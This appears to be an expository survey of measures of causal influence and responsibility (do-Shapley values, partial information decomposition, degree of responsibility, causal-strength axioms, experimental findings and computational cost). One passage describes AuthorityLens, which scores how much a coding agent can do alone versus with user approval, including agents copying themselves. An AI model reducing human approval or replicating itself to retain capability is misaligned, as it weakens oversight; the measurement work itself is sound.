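To divide a causal effect, we need to decide what a coalition of causes is worth. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, set the causes in S to given values by intervention, let the others take their natural course, and calculate the average outcome:

v(S) = E(Y | do(x_S)) − E(Y)

For example, a video streaming company wants to know how much discounts, sales calls and software bugs each contribute to keeping its customers. These causes also affect each other. Inserting v into Shapley's formula gives the do-Shapley values.

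Jung and colleagues derive them from four axioms of their own:

- Perfect assignment: the contributions sum to the effect of setting all the causes.
- Causal irrelevance: if setting a cause never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other causes we also set, its contribution is zero.
- Causal symmetry: if setting either of two causes has the same effect on that distribution, whichever others we also set, their contributions are equal.
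- Causal approximation: for each subset of the causes, the sum of their contributions approximates the effect of setting that subset. Over all subsets, the contributions minimise a weighted sum of squared errors.

Jung and colleagues prove that only the do-Shapley values satisfy all four. The approximation axiom replaces additivity, since the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in the effects it approximates. The axiom also defines effects by the average of Y, so a drug that changes only the spread of blood pressure still contributes nothing. Jung and colleagues note that one can use other functions of the distribution in place of the average.

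The average causal effect gives each switch zero influence on the hallway light, which the do-Shapley values correct. Suppose the light is normally on half the time, and it is now on with switch X up and switch Z down. Setting either switch alone to its current position leaves the probability that the light is on at ½, while setting both raises it to 1. The do-Shapley values divide this increase of ½ equally, giving each switch ¼.

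However, they satisfy only half of the zero-influence criterion. *Null importance* (2026) notes that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of v, and proves that a cause gets zero if intervening on it makes no difference. But a cause can also get zero when intervening on it does make a difference. Suppose a birth control pill directly causes some thrombosis but prevents twice as much by preventing pregnancy. Giving the pill alone lowers the risk of thrombosis, while giving it when pregnancy has already been prevented raises the risk by the same amount. The pill's do-Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is zero. Any method that averages positive and negative contributions has this problem.

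Credit is also hard to divide when causes form a chain. Suppose a manager gives one of two orders at random, a secretary passes it on without error, and the staff obey. Setting the manager's order has the same effect as setting the secretary's message, so causal symmetry gives them equal credit. With nine secretaries in a row, the manager gets only a tenth of the credit. Janzing and colleagues' intrinsic causal contribution gives the manager all of it, because the secretaries add nothing to the order they pass on. Jung and colleagues object that this measure violates causal symmetry. The objection is decisive if we want to know whose behaviour we could change to affect the staff, but not if we want to know where the order came from.

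The shares therefore depend on which causes we list. Jung and colleagues suggest that contributions may be easier to interpret if they cover only a chosen subset of causes, such as the direct causes of Y. In the chain, counting only direct causes gives the last secretary all the credit.

### What goes wrong with observation

Many earlier methods use v(S) = E(Y | x_S), the average outcome among cases where the causes in S happen to have the values x_S. Jung and colleagues show that this violates causal irrelevance, using an example in which two variables always match because of a hidden common cause, but only one of them affects the outcome.

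A lamp and a siren share a hidden circuit that is on half the time. The siren wakes a guard, who can't see the lamp. Someone who observes that the lamp is on should raise the probability that the guard is awake from ½ to 1, and observing the siren as well adds nothing. By symmetry, the lamp and the siren each get ¼ of influence based on these observations. With interventions, the lamp gets zero and the siren gets ½, because setting the lamp doesn't affect the guard.

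The error is in the quantity being divided, since the Shapley axioms divide it correctly. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) nevertheless considers the axioms too restrictive and gives up symmetry to bring in causal knowledge. Its method can restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. For the manager and the secretary, that gives the manager all the credit. But neither the lamp nor the siren causes the other, so both orders remain, and the lamp keeps its undeserved half of the credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which proposed the same formula as Jung and colleagues for models that can be queried directly, argues that intervention removes the need to give up symmetry. It treats the choice between symmetric and asymmetric shares as independent of the choice between observation and intervention.

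### Redundancy, synergy and their axioms

A Shapley value doesn't show why a cause gets its share. Two letters get half a bit each whether they contain the same one-bit message or a coded message and its key. But if one letter is lost, the message can still be read in the first case and not in the second.

Partial information decomposition keeps these cases apart. When v is mutual information and there are two sources, the two approaches have a simple relation:

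φ_X = unique to X + ½ redundancy + ½ synergy

This holds however we define redundancy, because φ_X is the average of I(X;Y), which contains the redundancy, and I(X;Y|Z), which contains the synergy. Someone who only needs the shares can therefore compute them without defining redundancy.

To define it, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, start from three axioms:

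- Symmetry: the order of the sources doesn't matter.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains everything in one of the others.

Once we know the redundancy of two sources, we can find the other parts by subtraction. With three sources, the information divides into 18 parts. One is the information available both from the first source alone and from the second and third together, but not from the second or third alone.

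Williams and Beer's own measure takes each possible outcome t of the target, finds the source that provides the least information about it, and averages over the outcomes:

I_min = Σ P(t) · minᵢ Σ P(xᵢ|t) log₂ ( P(t|xᵢ) / P(t) )

I_min compares how much information the sources provide, without checking whether it is the same information. Suppose the target is a record of two independent fair coins, and each source is one of the coins. Each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the coins have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that I_min doesn't fully capture redundancy, and proposes a different measure. The same critique led to the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy of two sources to equal their mutual information when the target is the pair of sources. In the coin example, the redundancy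 must therefore be zero.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved that no decomposition of three sources can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom if all the parts must be zero or positive. The hallway light is enough for the proof if the sources are the two independent switches and the light, and the target is a record of all three.

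1. Any two of the sources are independent, so by the identity axiom they have no redundancy about a record of those two.
2. Any two determine the third, so the complete record is only a relabelling of the record of two. No pair therefore has any redundancy about the complete record.
3. Each source provides 1 bit about the complete record, and these bits don't overlap, so the parts sum to at least 3 bits.
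4. The complete record contains only 2 bits, so some other part must be −1 bit or less.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, show that the proof doesn't need Rauh and colleagues' assumption of monotonicity, and needs the identity axiom only for independent sources. But step 2 requires an assumption that Rauh and colleagues never stated, that relabelling doesn't change the parts. Matthias and colleagues also extend the result to any larger number of sources.

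Because many researchers dispute the identity axiom, Matthias and colleagues prove a second theorem without it. They require nonnegative parts, invariance under relabelling, and the chain rule for redundancy, which takes the parts of a target one at a time. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties, but no decomposition does, even with two sources.

For the proof, let the sources be the two switches, X and Z, and let the target consist of switch X and the light. If we start with switch X, the redundancy is zero, because Z gives no information about X, and once we know X, the source X gives no further information about the light. If we start with the light, neither switch alone gives any information about it, but once we know the light, each switch reveals the position of X, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The redundancy can't depend on the order in which we list the parts of the target,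 so the three requirements contradict each other.

Matthias and colleagues show that any two of the three requirements are compatible. Williams and Beer's measure, for example, satisfies all but the chain rule. This theorem is more troubling than the first because each requirement is easy to defend on its own.

*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) argues that the trouble comes from the list of parts, not the choice of axioms. It constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals. We can picture each system as a building with three hallways, each with two switches and a light. One observer sees the first switch in every hallway, another sees the second switches, and a third sees the lights. The target consists of the first switch in hallway 1, the second switch in hallway 2 and the light in hallway 3.

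In both buildings, for each of these three bits, one observer knows it directly and the other two can work it out together. Lyu and colleagues therefore assign 1 bit to each of the same three parts in both buildings. In the first building, the three target bits are independent, so the total is 3 bits. In the second, the light in hallway 3 is on exactly when the other two target bits differ, so the total is 2 bits. No formula can recover the total from the parts, since the same parts would have to give both 3 and 2. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) had already used this kind of construction to show that no fixed selection of the parts always sums to the total.

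The conclusion depends on how Lyu and colleagues assign the parts. They look at each target bit separately and ignore relations between the bits. Matthias and colleagues instead require by definition that the parts sum to the total, so they wouldn't count the numbers for the second building as a decomposition. But they then have to accept a negative part or give up another axiom. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding explicit relations between the parts, which seems reasonable but leaves open how to measure those relations.

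None of these theorems is about causation. A decomposition of observational data can treat the lamp and the siren as fully redundant sources of information about the guard, although only the siren wakes him. To measure redundant influence, we would have to start from the results of interventions, but the inconsistencies would remain because they hold for any joint distribution of sources and target.

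### Share and capacity

Efficiency assumes that there is a fixed amount to divide. This is sensible for a prize or a bill for damages, but less so for power. If one person has the key to a safe and a second person gets a copy, the first can still open the safe alone. Yet any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must reduce the first person's share from 1 to ½, so no such rule can leave a person's score unchanged when someone else gains the same ability.

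Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, give up efficiency for this reason. They measure the authority of each participant in systems where AI agents based on language models work with human users and automated reviewers. For a given outcome, such as deleting a file, they look for minimal coalitions, which are groups that can bring about the outcome but couldn't if any member left. If the smallest minimal coalition that contains a participant has k members, the participant scores 1/k. A participant in no minimal coalition scores zero. The overall score is the average over a list of outcomes.

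Chen and colleagues derive the score from three requirements on a function f of the set D of coalition sizes available to a participant:

- Nullity: f is zero if D is empty.
- Calibration: if the only available size is k, f is 1/k.
- Irrelevance of dominated opportunities: adding sizes no smaller than the smallest one already in D doesn't change f.

These requirements leave only f(D) = 1/min D. If the smallest size in D is m, calibration gives 1/m when m is the only size, and by the third requirement, adding larger sizes doesn't change that value. The result depends mostly on the third requirement, which is strong. Under it, a participant who can act with any of a hundred partners scores the same as one who depends on a single partner.

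The table compares this measure of capacity with the two power indices. The scores are for A, B and, where there is one, C.

| Who can bring about the outcome | Shapley | Banzhaf | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Only A and B together | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| A with either B or C | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | ¾, ¼, ¼ | ½, ½, ½ |
| A alone, or B with C | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | ¾, ¼, ¼ | 1, ½, ½ |

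The power indices give A the same score when it has an independent double as when it needs B's approval. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement replication and the second separation. If an agent creates nine copies of itself that can each act alone, its Shapley value falls to a tenth and its Banzhaf index to 1/512, even though it can do as much as before.

Capacity has the opposite weakness, because it measures what a participant can help bring about but not what it can prevent. In the third row, the vote with weights 2, 1 and 1, A can block anything and neither B nor C can, but all three score ½.

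Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 599 outcomes. In the mode that asks for approval, the agent could bring about 318 of them alone and another 279 with the user, so it scored (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. Each copy it created also scored 0.764, and the original agent's score did not fall. With full access, the agent scored 1, although the number of outcomes the system could bring about rose only from 597 to 599, so the extra access mainly removed the user's part in decisions. The agent's share of the total influence could also rise with full access, but it would fall again if the agent copied itself.

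The capacity score does not depend on how likely or harmful an outcome is, or on how carefully a reviewer works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that human users accept most permission requests. An agent's score for an outcome falls from 1 to ½ when the agent needs a user's approval, even if that user approves every request.

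## Agreement with intuitive cases

The complaint that a user who approves every request shouldn't halve an agent's score rests on an example, not on an axiom. Much of the literature on causation argues this way. Someone describes a small system where nearly everyone agrees on what caused what, calculates a measure for it, and counts any disagreement against the measure. For a measure μ, the criterion is roughly:

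μ(A→Y) > μ(B→Y) whenever people agree that A influences Y more than B does

Even a measure that satisfies the axioms should be tested against intuitive cases, because axioms don't connect a formula to what people mean by "influence". If a measure satisfied an attractive set of axioms but gave a furnace no influence on the temperature of a house, we would doubt the measure. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, concede that a definition of this kind isn't right or wrong, but think we should still check how well it captures our intuitions.

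But people's judgements about causes also depend on what they think is right. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take one of a receptionist's pens, and the receptionist later has none left to write down a message. If the department allows only assistants to take pens, participants tend to say that the professor caused the problem. If it allows both, they are significantly less inclined to say so, even though the two people do the same thing. Participants still picked out the professor in a version where assistants never took pens and professors always did, so rarity alone doesn't explain the effect. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, participants with opposite moral views reached correspondingly opposite conclusions about what the people involved had caused.

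An intuition about the pens is therefore weak evidence against a measure that ignores rules. Cases where nobody has broken a rule are a safer place to start.

### Four test cases

Most of these intuitions are about a single occasion, while the average causal effect and causal strength summarise many occasions. To compute these measures, we have to specify how often each event happens. Suppose that Billy always throws a rock at a bottle, Suzy throws half the time, neither ever misses, and today both throw.

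In one version, the rocks arrive together, and either one alone would have shattered the bottle. Surely Suzy's throw contributed to the break. But the bottle breaks whether she throws or not, so the average causal effect of her throw is zero. Its causal strength is also zero, because replacing her throw with a random input changes nothing.

In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through where the bottle was. People now credit Suzy alone. Her average causal effect is still zero, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Causal strength does better if the graph has separate variables for throws and hits. When Suzy's rock hits, it breaks the bottle and also keeps Billy's rock from hitting it. If we cut only the arrow from her hit to the bottle, Billy's rock still misses, so the bottle breaks with probability ½. This contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit on the half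 of occasions when she throws, so the arrow's strength is ½ bit. A graph with only the two throws and the bottle is the same in both versions, so it can't distinguish them.

Statistical measures can also miss the influence of a regulator. A thermostat turns on a heater exactly when the weather is cold, which is half the time, and the room stays at 20 degrees. The room would fall to 10 degrees on a cold day without the heater and rise to 30 on a mild day with it. The heater obviously keeps the room warm, but the room's temperature never varies, so it has no correlation with the heater, and both mutual information and transfer entropy are zero.

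Measures that use interventions avoid this mistake. Forcing the heater on gives an average room temperature of 25 degrees and forcing it off gives 15, so the heater's average causal effect is 10 degrees. The causal strength of the arrow from the heater to the room is 1 bit, as it was for the light switches that always match. The arrow from the weather to the room also has a strength of 1 bit, although the weather's total effect is zero because the heater compensates for it. People might well disagree about whether the weather influences the room, so the weather is a poor test of whether a measure agrees with intuition.

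Omissions are harder still. Suppose some plants wilt on any day when nobody waters them. The gardener forgets to water them one day in ten, and a neighbour waters them one day in ten. Today neither did, and most people would say that the plants wilted because of the gardener. The average causal effect of not watering is 0.9 for the gardener and 0.1 for the neighbour, and the causal strengths are 0.42 and 0.05 bits. Both measures are higher for the gardener, but only because the gardener is usually reliable. If the gardener also forgot nine days in ten, both measures would be equal for the two people, even though only the gardener has a duty to water the plants.

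### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern designed a measure for single occasions. The plainest test of whether A caused B is whether B would have happened without A. This test clears Suzy when the rocks arrive together. Chockler and Halpern instead use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which lets us change some other variables before applying the test, provided that B still happens when A is in place. The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes we need:

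dr = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we must change to make B depend on A. If no permitted set of changes makes B depend on A, A is not a cause and the degree is zero.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. As with the error-correcting code, changing any single vote would not change the result. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, the degree is 1 for every supporter and 0 for every opponent.

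When the rocks arrive together, removing Billy's throw makes Suzy's decisive, so her degree is ½. When her rock arrives first, her degree is 1, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw without any further change. Billy's degree is 0. For it to be positive, the definition also requires that the bottle still break when Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and his rock misses as it actually did. This fails because the bottle would not break in that case.

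However, Chockler and Halpern admit that it may be unreasonable to imagine Billy, who never misses, throwing and missing. If we rule that situation out, we have to remove his throw, and Suzy's degree falls to ½. The measure therefore depends on which imaginary situations the modeller allows.

| Cause | Average causal effect | Causal strength | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock, hitting with Billy's | 0 | 0 | ½ |
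| Suzy's rock, hitting first | 0 | ½ bit | 1 |
| Heater on a cold day | 10 degrees | 1 bit | 1 |
| Gardener's failure to water | 0.9 | 0.42 bits | 1 |
| Neighbour's failure to water | 0.1 | 0.05 bits | 1 |

The degree of responsibility matches intuition in the rocks and heater cases, but not in the omission cases. If twenty people in the street could have watered the plants, each has a degree of 1.

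Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles contains a live bullet but not which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This definition does not resolve the problem with omissions, since the neighbour may know that the plants need water.

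The measure also doesn't depend on how many people share a decisive role. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern accept that responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger election, and mention work on a version that uses the Shapley value. Dividing the credit equally would give each of the hundred voters 1/100. The degrees can't be shares of a total, because they sum to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to less than 2 in the 11–0 vote.

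Another objection is that k counts changes but ignores their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who support the winner, one with 1,000 votes and one with a single vote. If the large voter may split the 1,000 votes, one change to a 500–500 split makes the single vote decisive, so the small voter has a degree of ½.

Chockler and Halpern raise a similar problem about a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100 pounds, and it collapses. The larger load seems to deserve more of the responsibility, but both people have a degree of 1, since the porch would have held without either load. (Chockler and Halpern put both degrees at ½, which doesn't follow from their definition.) They suggest giving each variable a weight:

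dr = wt(A) / ( wt(A) + wt(W) )

where W is the lightest set of other variables we have to change. But this porch requires no other changes, so both people still score 1. The weights help only if either load would have been enough. If the porch could bear just 50 pounds, the two people would score 0.9 and 0.1.

Lawyers may reject the idea that extra wrongdoers reduce anyone's responsibility. If Suzy and Billy together break Ned's $100 bottle and Billy cannot pay, Ned can sometimes recover the whole $100 from Suzy under American tort law.

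### Different axioms, different measures

Some philosophers have tried to choose a measure with axioms instead. In 2011, Branden Fitelson and Christopher Hitchcock compared the probabilistic measures that researchers in several fields had proposed for how strongly one event causes another. They noticed that some of the formulas differ only in scale. For instance, those of the psychologist Patricia Cheng and the statistician I. J. Good always rank causes in the same order. In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2017) builds on their comparison and asks which axioms lead to which measure.

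Let p be the probability of E when we bring about C, and q its probability when we bring about a contrasting situation, usually the absence of C. Sprenger assumes that causal strength is a function f(p, q) that never falls as p rises and never rises as q rises. He then considers several further axioms:

- Separability: if we widen the effect to include another outcome, the strength rises exactly when C makes that outcome more likely. For example, extra homework should have a stronger effect on "passing with or without honours" than on "passing with honours" only if it also makes ordinary passes more likely.
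- Multiplicativity: the strength of a chain C → X → E is the product of the strengths of its links.
- No dilution: adding an unrelated event to the effect leaves the strength unchanged.
- No dilution for prevention, with symmetry: the previous requirement holds when C makes E less likely, and if C causes one effect more than another, it prevents the absence of that effect more too.
- Conjunctive closure: if C causes each of two independent effects with strength t, it also causes the pair with strength t.
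- Conditional equivalence: if two effects amount to the same thing once C has happened, C causes them equally.

The proof for separability starts with another outcome that has the same probability y with and without C. Adding this outcome to the effect raises both p and q by y, and by the axiom the strength stays the same. Sprenger shows that f(p, q) = f(p + y, q + y) therefore holds for all values, so the strength depends only on p − q, the average causal effect.

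The other axioms lead to different measures. The table applies these measures to three drugs, which raise the chance of recovery from 50% to 80%, from 90% to 99%, and from 1% to 10%.

| Axiom | Measure | 50% to 80% | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability, or multiplicativity | p − q | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No dilution | p / q | 1.6 | 1.1 | 10 |
| No dilution for prevention, with symmetry | (p − q) / (1 − q) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
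| Conjunctive closure | log q / log p | 3.1 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Conditional equivalence | p | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Each drug comes first under at least one axiom. (Sprenger's preprint has the fraction for conjunctive closure upside down, which would make it fall as a drug improves.)

Sprenger defends p − q as the default measure. His best argument is against the no-dilution axiom. Rain in New York makes people there buy umbrellas but has no effect on whether Barcelona wins a football match. Rain should therefore be a weaker cause of "umbrella sales and a Barcelona win" than of umbrella sales alone, but p/q is the same for both. Under p/q, a painkiller also has as much effect on "less headache and lower cholesterol" as on headache alone, which could mislead a doctor.

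He also rejects comparing p with the overall probability of E, because the result depends on how many people receive the treatment. If 100 of 150 patients in a trial receive it, the difference can't exceed ⅓, but if only 50 do, it can reach ⅔.

The case for multiplicativity is weaker. For the earlier coin that copies a copy, the average causal effects multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the mutual information is 0.320 bits rather than the product, 0.531² = 0.282, and that doesn't seem wrong. Sprenger grants that multiplication may not be the only suitable way to combine links and prefers it partly for its simplicity.

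Backup causes also raise an objection to p − q. Suppose an assassin poisons the king's wine, and a second assassin will shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks it and dies. He would almost certainly have died either way, so p − q is about zero, while p is about 1. Sprenger replies that p measures whether a cause is sufficient. An umbrella is sufficient to keep someone dry in a desert, but we would hesitate to call it a strong cause of their staying dry. He limits his conclusion to how E would change if we intervened on C, and leaves actual causation aside. An earlier version of the paper, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2016), argued that no single measure can satisfy all the natural constraints. The later argument for a default measure therefore depends on first narrowing the question.

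### What people say in experiments

Icard and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged a similar case. Alex tosses a coin and rolls two dice, and wins if the coin shows heads and the dice total is high enough. He gets heads and a 12. Some participants read that he needed a total above 2, and others that he needed a total above 11. Those who read that he needed the unlikely roll were significantly less inclined to say that he won because of the coin. When either heads or a high enough roll would have won, the odds of the roll made no difference to judgements about the coin.

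The average causal effect matches participants' judgments only in the game where Alex needs both the coin and the roll. In that game, the coin's effect falls from 35/36 to 1/36 when the required roll becomes unlikely. When either is enough, the same change raises the coin's effect from 1/36 to 35/36, so the coin should seem far more important, but participants did not report this.

Experiments with rules instead of odds gave the same pattern. Suzy and Billy set off a motion detector that responds only when two people are in the room. Participants considered Suzy less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. In a version where one person was enough to set off the detector, Billy's breach of the rule made no difference to judgements about her.

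Icard and colleagues looked for a measure that reproduces three patterns: both of these, and the extra credit that a rule-breaking or unlikely cause gets when the outcome needs two causes. They found none that reproduces more than two, including all those in Fitelson and Hitchcock's survey. They therefore propose their own:

κ = P(not C) · necessity + P(C) · sufficiency

The idea is that people imagine alternatives. When they imagine that C is absent, they check whether the effect would have disappeared with everything else as it was. When they imagine that C is present, they check whether it would bring about the effect in general. P(C) is how readily they imagine C, which depends on both how common and how proper it is. If A is the other possible cause, then

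κ = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A) when the effect needs both causes

κ = P(C) when either is enough and both occur

When Alex needs both the coin and the roll to succeed, κ for his coin falls from 0.99 to 0.51 as the roll becomes unlikely. When either success is enough, κ stays at ½.

The formula also makes the new prediction that when either cause is enough on its own, people will give an abnormal cause less credit than a normal one. Icard and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments that asked about the person whose conduct varied. The result is good evidence against the theory that participants simply want to blame wrongdoers, because here breaking a rule makes someone seem less of a cause.

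Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also assume that people imagine alternatives, but think that they favour those close to what actually happened. Someone imagines that a variable X has the value x with probability

s · δ(x) + (1 − s) · P(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if X really had that value and 0 otherwise, and s measures how closely people stick to the facts. A cause then gets credit according to its correlation with the effect across these imagined cases. (This simple form requires that no common cause affect both.)

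For example, suppose Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One box has ten balls, one of them green, and the other has ten balls, four of them blue. She draws green and blue. With s = 0.73, the value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's new experiments, the correlation with winning is 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue one, so the rarer draw seems more of a cause.

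Quillien and Lucas tested both models on nine earlier data sets, including one on how much each state that Joe Biden won caused his victory in the 2020 presidential election. Both models fitted well. On four of the data sets, which concern credit and blame for a team's result, the correlation model also had smaller errors than a model based partly on the degree of responsibility, but most differences were small, such as 0.23 against 0.25.

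The later studies in this reanalysis, by Morris and colleagues in 2019 and O'Neill and colleagues in 2021, again found that people give an unlikely cause more credit when the effect needs both causes and less when either is enough. But they also found that when either is enough, a cause gets more credit if the alternative was unlikely. This finding contradicts one of the three patterns that κ was meant to explain, and κ can't account for it because P(A) doesn't appear in the formula for such cases. Quillien and Lucas then ran four experiments with three or more possible causes to distinguish between the models, and report that their own model fits better.

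Their model is therefore the best fit so far to judgements about simple systems, though much of the evidence comes from the people who proposed it. It does not cover all four test cases, because Quillien and Lucas assume that people have already excluded possible causes that played no part, such as Billy's late rock. Without that step, the model would give Billy's throw as much credit as Suzy's whenever people imagine both equally often. Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, instead model how people simulate physical events. They found that judgements about the same events differed greatly depending on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* extends this approach to omissions.

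Matching such judgements closely would make a measure of influence worse for many uses. The professor's influence on the supply of pens would change whenever the department changed its rules, even if the professor took the same pens. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a component fails has no use for this sensitivity to rules, but someone who wants to predict whom a jury will hold responsible needs it.

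*Plural Causes* reports that people can pick out several events together as the main cause of an outcome. Separate scores for each event can't capture that choice.

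## Computability and estimation from data

A measure that meets every criterion so far is still useless if nobody can work out its value. It should be possible to compute the value from a complete causal model, to do so in a reasonable time, and to estimate it from samples when the model is unknown. A measure can meet one of these demands and fail another. In a vote among 60 people, the Shapley value of one vote is a finite sum, but it has 2⁵⁹ terms, and a computer adding a billion terms per second would need 18 years. Causal strength can be easy to compute from a model but impossible to estimate from observation. Anyone who has the wiring diagram can calculate the strength of a light switch in a minute, but if two switches always match, observing them can't show how strong each one is.

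### Channel capacity

For a model with finitely many values, most of the measures are finite sums. Channel capacity is a maximum over infinitely many distributions of X, and in general no formula gives it directly. In 1972 Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method that gets as close to it as we like:

1. Start with a distribution r(x) that gives every input a positive probability, such as the uniform one.
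2. Calculate the average outcome, M(y) = Σ r(x) P(y|x).
3. For each input, calculate how much its outcomes differ from that average, d(x) = D( P(Y|x) || M ).
4. Multiply each r(x) by 2 to the power d(x), rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

Inputs with distinctive outcomes therefore become more frequent. The average of d(x) is the mutual information under the current distribution, so the capacity is at least that large. The capacity is also no larger than the highest d(x), because the mutual information under any other distribution is at most the average of d(x) under that distribution. We can stop when these two bounds are nearly equal.

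Suppose a faulty doorbell rings half the time when someone presses it and never otherwise. If we start with a press frequency of 50%, d is 0.208 bits for pressing and 0.415 bits for not pressing, so the capacity is between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. The first update lowers the press frequency to 46%. After ten updates, the bounds differ by less than 0.001 bits. They converge to 0.322 bits, and the press frequency converges to 40%.

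Each round goes through every combination of input and outcome, which is quick for a doorbell. But an agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible plans over 20 steps, so this method can't calculate its empowerment over that period unless we can group plans that have the same effect.

### Counting coalitions

Shapley and Banzhaf values are hard to compute for a different reason, the number of coalitions. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, credit earlier researchers with proving that both are #P-complete in weighted votes. This means that a fast method for either would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size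 of the problem.)

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, prove that for both indices, even deciding in which of two weighted votes a player has more power is about as hard as counting.

These results concern the worst case, in which the numbers of votes can be enormous. With small numbers, we can group coalitions by their total votes. In the earlier example, A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three. We write a factor 1 + x for each single vote and multiply:

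(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x²

The coefficients show that B and C form one coalition with no votes, two with one vote and one with two votes. A is decisive when the others have one or two votes, as they do in three of the four coalitions, so A's Banzhaf index is ¾. Kakimura and Terai use fast multiplication of such polynomials to find the Banzhaf indices of all n players in about n + q log q steps, where q is the number of votes needed, and the Shapley values in about nq log q steps. This is practical for a parliament but not if q has 30 digits. Even then, the method in Aziz and Paterson's *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) finds the Banzhaf index quickly if there are only a few different weights.

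Random sampling also avoids most of the computation. If we draw 10,000 random orders of the players and count how often a given player is decisive, the standard error of that player's Shapley value is at most 0.005, however many players there are. Sampling is less useful for finding causes that have no influence at all. It can't show that a share is exactly zero, because a player who is decisive once in a trillion orders will look the same as one who never is. Kakimura and Terai note that even approximating the Shapley value to within a constant factor is intractable under standard assumptions. Such an approximation would have to give zero to null players and to nobody else, so it would identify them, which is itself a hard problem.

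Causal contributions also require the value of each coalition, which is an average outcome. If the causes are independent of each other, computing such averages is the only real difficulty. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) shows that a Shapley value can be computed from 2n averages of the model's output, where n is the number of causes, and a Banzhaf value from only two. Both are therefore fast to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but not for logistic regression, whose average output is hard to compute exactly. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values are also intractable for some kinds of neural network, even in their simplest version, which gives every missing input a fixed reference value.

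To compute the degree of responsibility, we have to find k, the smallest number of changes that makes the effect depend on the cause. We can ask whether 500 changes would be enough, then 250 or 750, and so on, so a model with 1,000 variables needs about ten questions. But each question is hard. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows that if every variable has two values, the problem is complete for FP^NP[log n], which means roughly log n questions, each as hard as finding a solution that is easy to check once found. Chockler and Halpern show that the questions are even harder in general models, because checking a proposed set of changes is itself hard. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) finds that under an updated definition of causation, models with two-valued variables are no longer easier. Many individual cases are still simple. In the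 11–0 election, for example, all the votes are alike, so we only have to count how many must change.

### Giving up an axiom for speed

One response to the cost of the Shapley value is to build a limit on computation into the axioms. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that uses only 2n + 2 coalition values: those of the empty coalition, each player alone, everyone except one player, and everyone. With 20 players, that is 42 values instead of 1,048,576. The rule first gives each player the average of what they add when they join first and when they join last:

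bᵢ = ½ [ v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N without i) ]

Here N is the set of all players and ∅ is the empty coalition. These amounts usually don't sum to the total, so the rule divides the difference equally among the players who contribute something in at least one of the two positions, and gives the other players nothing.

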